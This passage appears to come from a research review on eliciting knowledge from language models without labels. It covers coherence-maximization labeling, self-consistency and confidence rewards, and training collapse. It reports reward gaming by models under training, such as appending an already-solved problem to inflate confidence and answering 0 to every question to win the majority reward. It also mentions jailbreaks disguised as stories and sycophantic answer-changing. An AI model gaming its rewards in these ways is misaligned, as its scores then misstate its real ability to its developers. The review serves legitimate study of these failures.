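| Everyday morality | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65 | 86 |
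| Everyday morality | Mistral, 7 billion | 67 | 96 |
| Which outcome is more pleasant | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 52 | 60 |
| Which outcome is more pleasant | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 76 | 82 |
| Which outcome is more pleasant | Mistral, 7 billion | 49 | 60 |

Judgments about justice and duty were in between, rising from about 58% to 80% with the smaller Llama model. The comparisons of outcomes, which the benchmark uses to test utilitarian reasoning, were the hardest. In one example, the model must judge whether playing hide-and-seek with a brother who giggled was more pleasant than playing with a brother who got tired enough to nap without whining. These outcomes differ only slightly, so a model might have no firm concept to apply consistently.

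Fine-tuning on the method's labels slightly beat fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models on Norm Bank, and matched it on most of the ETHICS tasks. The two results aren't fully comparable, because Alizadeh and colleagues describe the human-label baseline as a fine-tuned chat model, while the unsupervised version started from the pretrained model.

"Correct" here means agreement with the people who labeled the data. The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and Norm Bank's creators present it as a record of its participants' views, not as a standard. High accuracy therefore shows that pretrained models have learned common moral opinions in these populations, not that those opinions are right. A method that selects coherent labels can't detect whether they are.

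The third test measured social bias. Alizadeh and colleagues adapted it from Delphi, an earlier research project on machine moral judgment. Delphi's benchmark combines 38 human rights with 213 identities to make 8,094 statements, such as that women have the right to equal pay. Pretrained models gave the wrong answer in 11.97% of cases, chat models in 9.85%, and models using internal coherence maximization in 4.1%. The improvements were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

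This test is a poor fit for the method. It measures how consistently a model affirms each right for each group, so a model that marked every statement true would make no errors. Mutual predictability also favors giving every item the same label, which ruined the Alpaca labels when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule. Some of the drop in errors could therefore come from uniform labeling rather than better moral judgment. A test that also included false statements about rights would separate the two explanations.

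### The opinions of particular groups

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used the method to predict what particular groups of people think. Feng also worked on the original method. For each group, the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled example answers by whether they were that group's. The chat version of the same model then read the labeled examples and predicted the group's answers to new questions.

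The benchmarks covered survey answers from 13 countries, the views of US Democrats, Republicans and independents, the response styles that four types of user preferred, and open-ended answers on political topics. An AI judge scored the open-ended answers from 0 to 5. The other rows show accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Examples labeled by the method | Examples with golden labels |
|---|---|---|
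| Opinions by country | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| Opinions by US political affiliation | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| Preferred style of response | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| Open-ended political answers | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Mahbub and colleagues repeated the experiment after altering the method's labels at random, keeping accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. They averaged the results of five such sets. The altered labels did worse than the originals on all four benchmarks, by about eight points on both sets of survey questions. On the country questions, they were no more useful than no examples.

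These results bear on the objection that consistency can't separate a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it simulates. The same pretrained model produced one coherent set of labels for Democrats and another for Republicans. Coherence made each set usable, but the group named in the prompt determined whose views the labels expressed. This is an advantage when the goal is to represent a group, but when the goal is the truth, the prompt has to name a point of view that the model associates with being right.

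The method also needs a capable model that knows the group well. Across six models from three families, it usually recovered most of the gain from golden labels, but on the country questions only the largest Llama model recovered all of it. The smallest OLMo 3 model did worse with the method's examples than with no examples on three of the four benchmarks. Accuracy rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and fell for Brazil.

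For the three countries with the lowest accuracy (Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain), Mahbub and colleagues tried adding a few correct answers. After an initial search, they picked the question whose label was least predictable from the others, set its label to the correct answer, and ran the search again. They did this once in each of four splits of the data, so each country needed four correct answers. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%, compared with 42% when the question was chosen at random and 37% when it was chosen by a standard technique for selecting informative examples.

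One correct label per search provides very little information, yet the gain was 33 points. Several very different labelings may have been coherent, and the added label may have led the search to a better one. The researchers ran these searches from a single random seed, so part of the gain could also be luck.

In all three countries, using the correct labels lowered the coherence score but raised accuracy on new questions. Without them, the search had found labels that fit together better but matched the surveys less well. The researchers could identify these three countries only because they had the survey answers, since the coherence score did not reveal the problem.

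## 2025–2026: rewards from a model's own confidence and agreement

Internal coherence maximization builds a set of labels and then trains a model on them. A parallel line of work uses reinforcement learning without these labels. The model answers each question several times, and a formula scores each response either by how confident the model was while writing it or by whether it reached the most frequent answer. The reward comes directly from the model under training, whereas the Claude assistants described earlier learned from a separate reward model trained on coherent labels.

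In short training runs on math problems, rewarding a model for confidence or for agreement among its own answers has often worked about as well as rewarding it for correct answers. Longer runs have often ruined the model. When the model's most frequent answer is wrong, these rewards make it more certain of that answer.

### Training toward the most frequent answer

Researchers first used voting to answer questions, without further training the model. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Google's PaLM 540B scored 56.5% with one chain of reasoning per problem and 74.4% when researchers took the most frequent answer from 40 chains, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

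Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, turned the vote into a training signal. They started with a pretrained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and trained it in rounds:

1. The chat version of the model writes extra problems, without answers, that resemble existing ones.
2. The model under training answers each problem eight times.
3. The researchers drop any problem whose most frequent answer gets fewer than half of the votes.
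4. They pair a response that reached the most frequent answer (the winner) with one that reached the least frequent (the loser).
5. They train the model to prefer the winner, and give more weight to pairs with a wide margin.

With k responses per problem, the weight of a pair is

w = (votes for the winner's answer − votes for the loser's answer) / k

and the loss is

loss = −w × log σ(β × [g(winner) − g(loser)]) − α × w × (average log-probability of the winner's words)

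Here σ is the sigmoid function, and g is how much the log-probability of a response has risen since the round began. The first term raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the second raises the winner's probability directly. Prasad and colleagues set β to 0.5 and α to 1.

Suppose five of eight attempts at the pictures problem give 31, two give the correct answer, 41, and one gives 36. Because 31 has more than half the votes, the problem stays in the training set. The weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5, and the model learns to prefer a wrong solution. Prasad and colleagues assume this is rare because a model's mistakes are often random and seldom lead to the same wrong answer several times.

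On GSM8K, that assumption held well enough. The table gives accuracy in percent on unseen problems, after two rounds for the trained models.

| Training signal | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 41.2 |
| An existing reward model | 50.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on majority answers | 56.7 |
| Preference for majority answers, weighted by margin | 63.9 |
| Preference for correct answers | 64.3 |

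On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the method raised accuracy from 14.5% to 19.7%, again within a point of the result from training on correct answers. Although the training itself used no correct answers, the researchers used held-out problems with known answers to choose the voting threshold and decide which version of the model to keep.

The signal also weakened as training went on. After one round, the model agreed with itself so often that the researchers had trouble finding losing responses and had to sample eight more responses with extra randomness. They stopped after two rounds.

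### Rewarding agreement during reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, put the vote inside reinforcement learning, where the model changes after every batch and the next vote reflects the change. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. The researchers then train on 32 of the responses with the reward

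R = 1 if the response's answer matches the most frequent answer, and 0 otherwise

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard contest problems, MATH-500 is a sample from MATH, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
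| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, the learning curve of Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close to that of the same model trained on the correct answers to the test.

Some of the gain probably comes from the model learning, through the vote, to stop rambling and state answers it could already find. Before training, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest. A model limited mainly by its mathematical ability should do much better on the easy ones. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 71.2% of the easiest and 39.2% of the hardest, and its responses to the easiest problems were about a quarter as long.

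#### Accurate rewards from wrong labels

On AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which served as the label, was right on only 37% of the questions at the start, yet Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the rewards were correct. Even when the label is wrong, a wrong response that differs from it correctly gets a reward of 0, which they call a "Lucky Hit". Most wrong responses differed from the label because the model's wrong answers were widely scattered, with the most frequent answer making up only 16.6% of its responses.

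Even with 92% accuracy, the reward can reinforce only wrong answers on some questions. Suppose that out of 20 responses, three give the same wrong answer, one gives the correct answer, and the other 16 are all wrong in different ways. The three matching responses get 1 when they should get 0, and the correct response gets 0 when it should get 1. The other 16 rewards are right, so the reward is 80% accurate, but every response that training reinforces is wrong. This happens whenever the most common answer is wrong.

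The model's final score on AIME 2024 was 40.2%, close to the 37% of questions on which its initial majority answer was right. This is what we would expect if training mostly made the model give its most frequent answers more consistently. But on AMC, an easier contest, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority answers, so the majority votes must have improved during training.

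### Rewarding confidence

A vote needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoid this requirement by rewarding confidence in the wording of the whole response. At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Their reward, self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from being all equal:

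self-certainty = −1/(n × V) × sum over i and j of log(V × pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, V is the vocabulary size, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i.

In the same month, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used negative entropy as the only reward. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. Averaged over the response, the reward is

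negative entropy = 1/n × sum over i and j of pᵢⱼ × log pᵢⱼ

(Zhao and colleagues also test this reward, but the formula in their appendix has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, since it would reward uncertainty.)

The table compares the two rewards at a single position, for an imaginary vocabulary of four tokens.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
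| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | −0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| 0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.80 | −0.02 |

Negative entropy can't rise above zero, so it hardly changes once the model is nearly certain, whereas self-certainty has no upper limit and keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become less likely. Neither formula includes whether the answer is correct, so both rewards rely on the assumption that a model is usually more confident when it is right.

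Zhao and colleagues had the model write seven responses to each problem. They scored each response by its self-certainty minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then made the more confident responses more likely. The table gives accuracy in percent for a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 7,500 MATH problems. The last two columns are for writing programs and predicting a program's output, which were not part of the training.

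| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Writing code | Predicting output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most frequent answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Models rewarded for self-certainty scored two to three points lower on math than models rewarded for correct answers, but higher on code. With the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, rewarding self-certainty matched or beat rewarding correct answers on both math benchmarks. In a control run, random rewards badly damaged the 3-billion-parameter model, so the gains don't come from reinforcement learning alone.

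The code results probably reflect instruction following more than programming skill. The model trained on self-certainty tended to explain its reasoning before writing code, while in one example the model trained on correct answers returned the empty template it was supposed to fill in. The same effect is clearer in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The pretrained version produced repetitive nonsense in the chat format and solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems. After training on its own confidence, it solved 71.1%. The training included no mathematics except unanswered problems, so the model must have had most of the ability already.

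Agarwal and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on negative entropy alone did as well as or better than models trained by standard methods on 60,000 labeled examples. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found improvements across several model families. The largest gains were in math models that had scored near zero before training because they struggled to follow instructions. Confidence in the last few tokens of a response, where the answer usually appears, correlated best with accuracy.

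### What happens when training continues

The stable results from self-certainty come from short runs. Zhao and colleagues trained their small models for only 58 updates, one pass through the data. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model for two passes, accuracy stayed at its peak with self-certainty as the reward but steadily declined with negative entropy. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with negative entropy failed within a few updates, and the model ended up repeating a single character whatever the prompt.

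Self-certainty was also sensitive to the training setup. The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at the start of training under the original settings, so the researchers had to simplify the prompt and lower the learning rate. When they scored responses with a frozen copy of the original model instead of the current one, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved to its responses, which raised the average confidence. Responses became much longer, and accuracy collapsed around the hundredth update.

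Later experiments had less favorable results. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tested four modified versions of training on self-certainty. Three discarded a random share of the responses, and the fourth replaced the score with a yes-or-no reward for the two most confident responses. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Version | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|
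| Discard 10% of responses | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| Discard 20% | 72.8 | 3.1 |
| Discard 40% | 72.7 | 15.1 |
| Reward only the top two | 75.9 | 6.1 |

The version with the highest peak reached it at step 20 and had fallen to 21.8% by step 80. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found the same rise and fall across several methods that reward internal signals. Early in training, the models overanalyze, and pushing them toward confidence helps. Later they become overconfident, use far fewer transitional words and reason less. Models with a strong background in mathematics held up better.

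The best-documented collapse comes from majority voting, which rewards a model for matching its own most frequent answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on 17,398 contest problems, with 32 responses per problem. At first, accuracy on other contests rose as fast as it did when the reward was based on correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then fell sharply. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped, because the model was now writing essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

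A model that ends every response to every question in 0 earns the maximum reward, because all its responses agree and each one matches the majority. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a small model trained this way on science problems. Asked for the mass of sucrose in a solution, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a problem about the speed of a wheel. Both responses received the full reward. The training had damaged the model's final answers before it destroyed the model's ability to work them out.

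Majority voting handles each question separately, so no rule stops the model from giving the same answer to all of them. In internal coherence maximization, the consistency rule blocks the equivalent shortcut of labeling every claim "True".

A model is less likely to collapse into giving every problem the same answer when it trains on a small test set. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer per problem and kept its accuracy. Once all the responses to a problem agree, they all get the same reward, and training has nothing left to reinforce. A large dataset keeps introducing new problems, and giving them all the same answer becomes the easier way to raise the reward. This may explain why Zuo and colleagues, who also trained on small test sets, saw few collapses.

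Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop training at the peak, which they could find using correct answers for 1% of the data. Another was to take the majority answers from the original model once and keep them fixed, which gave similar accuracy and stayed stable. The third was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, judged by the size of the majority. The model then kept improving for three passes through the data and reached about the same level as training on correct answers to the full set.

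### When the most frequent answer is wrong

None of these remedies corrects a false belief. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. The chance that the correct answer wins a vote of 15 samples is the chance of getting at least 8 correct:

sum over k from 8 to 15 of C(15, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.79

Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 15 samples are correct. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 0.21. The table shows how the chance changes with the number of samples.

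| Samples in the vote | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting over a model's samples amplifies whichever answer the model already favors, so taking more samples helps when that answer is right and hurts just as much when it is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a corresponding result for training. When the reward goes to the model's most probable answer, the probability of that answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

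Training a model to agree with itself can raise its benchmark score while making its errors harder to detect. If a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each of four fifths of a test's questions and a 40% chance on each of the rest, its average accuracy is 56%. Training it to always give the most common answer among 15 samples would raise accuracy to about 67%. But it would then give the same wrong answer every time to about a third of the questions. Before training, its answers to these questions varied, so anyone who sampled it several times could see that it was unsure.

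Whether the majority vote picks the correct answer depends on how the errors are distributed. If a model answers correctly only 30% of the time, the correct answer still wins when the other 70% is spread over many different answers. This is common on contest problems with numerical answers, where a model can go wrong in many ways. GPQA questions offer only four choices, so wrong answers are less spread out, which may be one reason the gains there were small. Shared misconceptions are worse because they lead to the same wrong answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a majority formed this way as reflecting a "systematic but incorrect bias".

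*From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked the share of Qwen2.5-7B's responses on AIME 2024 that agreed with the majority. This share grew much faster under training with majority voting than under training on correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

#### Repairs from 2026

Researchers have tried to make the votes more reliable or to keep the model from settling too early. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) mathematically analyzes training on a single problem. Raising the randomness of the sampling changes how fast the model collapses onto its initial majority, but not whether it does. Methods that encourage all answers equally can keep the correct one among the samples, but they don't change which answers are more probable, so they can't overturn a wrong majority. Keeping the correct answer among the samples still matters, because even a perfect outside evaluator can't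 choose it if the model no longer produces it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the vote's error into two parts. The first is sampling error, as when a model that is right 60% of the time produces 15 answers and the vote among them is wrong. The second arises when the model's most probable answer is wrong, which they conclude researchers generally can't detect without external supervision. Their method therefore addresses only sampling error, by changing the model less where the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

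*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) lists other approaches, such as estimating the reward from the whole distribution of answers or filtering out ambiguous samples. These use the same samples more carefully, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that even with safeguards, the reward remains tied to the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the exception because it uses tools to check the sampled attempts before the vote, so a popular wrong answer can lose. However, the tools are an outside evaluator, and the method helps only on questions they can check.

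### Training for the same answer across prompts

A model can also respond inconsistently to different wordings of a question. Many models change a correct answer when the user mentions preferring another one, and many answer a harmful request they would normally refuse if someone disguises it, for example as a scene in a story (a "jailbreak"). *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tests a remedy that adds the user's preference or the disguise to a prompt and trains the model to respond as it did to the original, using its own earlier response as the target.

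The study compares training the model to produce the same output for both prompts with training its activations to match. Training on outputs defended better against jailbreaks, although the researchers had expected more from training on activations. Training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. Neither method requires developers to write ideal responses by hand, and the targets don't go out of date because the current model can generate new ones.

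This use of consistency is less prone to collapse than voting. If developers collect the clean responses before training, the targets differ between questions, so a model that gave every question the same answer would score badly. But a clean response may be wrong, and training on it would make the mistake harder to correct. The method also requires people to decide which changes to a prompt are irrelevant. If a user's remark contains real evidence that the model's first answer was wrong, the model should change its answer, but a model trained to ignore such remarks would keep the wrong one.

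## January 2026: which parts of the method do the work

Internal coherence maximization combines several steps, and the 2025 results did not show which of them matter. In a forum post of January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the steps separately. On the same benchmarks, they came close to the performance of golden labels by reusing the model's predictions as examples and removing contradictions, two steps that take little compute. They left out the search for mutually predictable labels, although Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability "the most important term" behind their own results.

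Wen and colleagues had shown that the method can often succeed without the consistency rule, but they report no run without mutual predictability. Shrivastava and colleagues started with a bare prompt and added the other parts, without ever optimizing mutual predictability directly.

### Five possible causes

Shrivastava and colleagues list five parts of the method that could explain its accuracy:

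1. The search starts from a few randomly labeled examples. Even with wrong labels, examples show the model what the task is about and which words to answer with.
2. Each label the search accepts goes into the prompt for later ones. If the model's predictions improve as the prompt fills up, the improvement feeds on itself. The researchers call this bootstrapping.
3. The search tends to reject uncertain labels. The model may therefore label easy examples first and use them to work out the hard ones.
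4. The consistency rule excludes contradictory labels, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong.
5. The search looks for labels that the model can infer from one another, which is mutual predictability.

They used the same datasets and Llama models as Wen and colleagues, and tested each set of labels in two ways. In one, they put labeled examples in the prompt and had the pretrained model judge new claims. In the other, they labeled 512 examples, fine-tuned the model on them, had the updated model label the next 512, and repeated this for three passes through the training set. They then tested the fine-tuned model without examples in the prompt.

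Their main measure is how much of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden labels a method closes:

share recovered = (method − zero-shot) / (golden labels − zero-shot)

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy was about 51% zero-shot, about 61% with four randomly labeled examples, and up to about 68% with golden-labeled examples. Random labels therefore produced about 59% of the largest gain from golden labels (10 of 17 points). The table gives the range across datasets for the simplest method and for the best combination.

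| Source of the labels | Examples in the prompt | Repeated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Reused predictions, contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

### Random labels

For the simplest method, the researchers picked training examples at random, marked half of them true and half false regardless of content, and put them in the prompt. The figures in the table come from prompts with two such examples.

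On Alpaca, which asks which of two responses is better, a single example with a random label brought the model within one point of its accuracy with golden labels. Four such examples added about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so the gain must come from the model understanding the task better. The models that scored near chance zero-shot in 2025 could therefore already make many of these judgments, but the bare prompt elicited them poorly.

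Part of the problem was an extra space that the 2025 code left at the end of each prompt, after "I think this Claim is". Llama models usually store a word and the space before it as one token, so in their training text a separate space at the end of a phrase mostly comes before a number. In an example from Shrivastava and colleagues, the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but if the prompt ends with a space, it continues with a distance from Spain. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with random examples more. The 2025 comparisons with zero-shot prompting therefore probably overstated the advantage of internal coherence maximization somewhat, though the space may have lowered the method's own scores too.

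### Reusing predictions

Random labels stopped helping on GSM8K at about 61%, while golden labels kept raising accuracy up to 16 examples. Shrivastava and colleagues closed this gap with predictions from the model itself:

1. The model labels a random subset of the training data without any examples.
2. The researchers draw eight of these predictions at random, half of them "True" and half "False", and put them in the prompt.
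3. With this prompt, the model labels a new subset.
4. The researchers put a larger sample of the new predictions in the next prompt. They used 128 to judge test claims directly, or 32 to produce labels for fine-tuning.

On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level reached with golden labels. GSM8K needed at least two rounds to improve much, and on Alpaca there was little left to gain over random labels. More rounds or longer prompts added one or two points at most, and starting from random labels instead of zero-shot predictions made little difference.

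Drawing equal numbers of "True" and "False" predictions also keeps the prompt from encouraging the same label for every claim. But this step assumes that about half of the claims are true, which was roughly true on these benchmarks and may not be elsewhere.

To test whether it helps to label easy examples first, the researchers kept only the 64 most confident "True" predictions and the 64 most confident "False" ones out of every 512. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, where the model's confident predictions were clearly more accurate than the rest. With more rounds, it was hardly better than choosing predictions at random. The rejection rule of the original search may favor easy examples early on, as the researchers suspected, but this doesn't seem to help much.

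### Removing contradictions

Consistency mattered more than the 2025 experiments suggested. On Alpaca, the researchers removed contradictions as the fine-tuning variant of internal coherence maximization does, by marking as true only the more probable of two opposite claims.

Without this step, a model that leans toward "True" on every claim scores exactly 50% on such pairs, however well it can tell the responses apart. Wen and colleagues reported 50% for the pretrained model on Alpaca, though that figure alone doesn't show that a bias toward "True" was the cause. But a rule containing no information about helpfulness can reveal a judgment that doesn't show in the raw answers.

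Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions made consistent in this way almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but fell short on TruthfulQA. The researchers applied the rule only to training labels. When a finished model judges a claim, it may have no competing answer to compare it with. The GSM8K test set also contains exactly one right and one wrong solution per problem, so enforcing consistency there would reveal information about the correct labels.

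Other people who worked with the method reached similar views. In a note under the announcement by Wen and colleagues, the mentor of the follow-up project wrote that the project's early results had made them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, also replicating the method, agreed that consistency was a much larger factor, along with the words that name the concept, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness". The five candidate causes don't include this wording, because every method in the comparison, including zero-shot prompting, relies on it.

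### Whether mutual predictability matters at all

These experiments show that a method can do well without calculating mutual predictability, but the property may still be useful. Shrivastava and colleagues themselves point out that when the model labels a new claim after reading its earlier labels, it picks the label that those make most probable, so the finished set is likely to be fairly predictable anyway. Qiu and colleagues argue more broadly that several ways of improving a model without feedback, including debate and internal coherence maximization, are special cases of looking for jointly predictable behavior.

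The two studies are compatible if the parts can replace one another. Wen and colleagues found that removing consistency often reduced performance only slightly, and Shrivastava and colleagues found the same when they dropped the explicit search. Neither group ran every combination of parts, which would be needed to test this fully. In later stress tests, Canavan and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, used reused predictions instead of internal coherence maximization because the labels were about as accurate and took much less compute.

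### The European cities in TruthfulQA

The consistency rule in the experiments used golden labels, so it required London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to get the same label as answers to the question about the largest European city that isn't a national capital. The rule that Wen and colleagues describe lets a model mark Saint Petersburg true and the three capitals false, a mistake that the rule in the experiments forbids.

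The leak also affects mutual predictability. If all four claims are marked true, the prompt asserts that four different cities are the biggest, an obvious contradiction. The model may then give those labels lower probabilities, which lowers the score. Marking all four claims false, which is correct, creates no such contradiction.

Switching to the published rule would not have worked either. One TruthfulQA question asks for cities that get less rainfall than Boston, and many cities do. A rule that allowed only one true answer would force the model to mislabel the other correct answers.

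Wen and colleagues had found their results "suspiciously close to training with actual labels", so they checked for leaks by copying the dataset into a new file without the labels and running the algorithm again. This check would miss the problem if the file kept the group identifiers, which the consistency rule needs. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the leaking rule so that their scores would be comparable, and they warn that some of the accuracy on TruthfulQA, including their own, may come from it. Their results from reused predictions alone, which don't depend on the rule, also moved toward the golden-label score, so the leak doesn't fully explain the results.

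### Thirty thousand examples instead of two thousand

GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many training examples as the roughly 2,000 used in 2025, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with about 30,000. Accuracy rose by about 10 points with golden labels. With the model's own labels, it mostly didn't rise, and in some runs it collapsed to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data.

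Their explanation is that a small training run mainly brings out what the model already knows, while a large one can also teach it something new. Golden labels, unlike the model's own, contain new information about the hard cases. On this view, the score from golden labels at 2,000 examples was the ceiling for a training run too small to teach the model much, not the ceiling for the task.

The collapse came from relabeling during training, when each batch of labels depended on a model already trained on its own earlier labels. Labeling the data once and keeping the labels fixed prevented the collapse. It also prevented collapse in models trained on their own majority votes. But with small training sets, fixed zero-shot labels did significantly worse than labels updated during training, even after contradictions were removed. Fixed labels from the other simple methods did no better with large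 training sets than with small ones.

The study did not test internal coherence maximization on 30,000 examples, so the method may do better with that many. If it also gained nothing from the extra examples, its gap to golden labels on GSM8K would grow from about one point to about eleven. The reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet also learned more from careful human labels, which is consistent with a wider gap.

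### The failed reproduction

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried running internal coherence maximization itself, using Wen and colleagues' published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. With two possible labels and a sample of that size, that is no better than guessing. On the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, accuracy reached about 65% and drifted down to about 60%, well below the roughly 75% they got by simply asking the same model with a somewhat different prompt.

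Stopping at the peak would have given much better labels, but finding the peak requires correct labels, and the method is meant for cases without them. The original team confirmed that the settings matched those used for the published results. Other researchers had reported similar problems to Shrivastava and colleagues.

However, Wen and colleagues report that one of them replicated the findings on the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku using separately written code. Alizadeh and colleagues used the method on different data and got good labels for moral judgments. The algorithm can evidently work, so the failure may lie in the released code or in how sensitive the search is to details. Until someone finds the cause, the main evidence for the published accuracy on Alpaca and on author's gender is the original team's own runs.

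Cost makes the question harder to settle. To decide whether to keep a new label, the search recalculates the probability of every label in the set, and each of these takes one pass of the model over a prompt. With n examples, the set contains about n/2 labels on average during the search, so the total is at least

n × n/2 = n²/2 passes

For 256 examples this is about 33,000 passes. A single search over the 2,560 GSM8K claims would take about 3.3 million, a hundred times as many for ten times the data. The prompts also get longer as the set grows. Labeling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model took hours on four Nvidia H200 data-center chips. With predictions reused and up to 128 examples in the prompt, labeling 1,000 examples from the same dataset took about 40 minutes.

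The first version of the 2025 paper greatly understated how much computation the method needs. An appendix reported two to four forward passes per example, measured on 128 examples. The revised version gives the same numbers but labels them iterations. With 128 examples, each iteration takes about 64 passes on average, so the method actually needed roughly 130 to 250 passes per example.

### How the 2025 claims hold up

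These results strengthen the claim that pretrained models already contain concepts such as mathematical correctness and helpfulness. If two random examples or a simple consistency rule can bring out most of the ability, it must have been there before training. The claim to match golden labels holds for small training sets on GSM8K and Alpaca, at least for the simple methods, but it is in doubt on TruthfulQA because of the leak.

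Wen and colleagues reported about 65% accuracy on author's gender without examples and 80% with golden labels, a gap of 15 points for the method to close. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% and 78%, and could not fully explain why their results differed. A three-point gap leaves any elicitation method little room to improve accuracy. The model still beats the human annotators, who were right 60% of the time, but it does so almost as well without examples. Random examples lowered its accuracy on this task, while one round of reused predictions was enough to match golden labels.

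These results weaken the claim about why the method works more than any other. Simple methods do nearly as well on these benchmarks, so high scores there are weak evidence that mutual predictability overcomes the 2023 objection that many features besides truth satisfy a consistency rule. Shrivastava and colleagues also consider the benchmarks a weak test, writing that closing most of the gap on them is "not a very high bar", and the same group later built harder ones.

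These criticisms apply less to the experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues designed for data of that kind a variant that replaces long prompts with fine-tuning. It is close to what Shrivastava and colleagues did with consistent zero-shot labels and repeated fine-tuning, apart from the rule that no copy of the model relabels examples it has just trained on. The variant also avoids the quadratic scaling, and whether it works does not depend on the search that nobody could reproduce from the released code.

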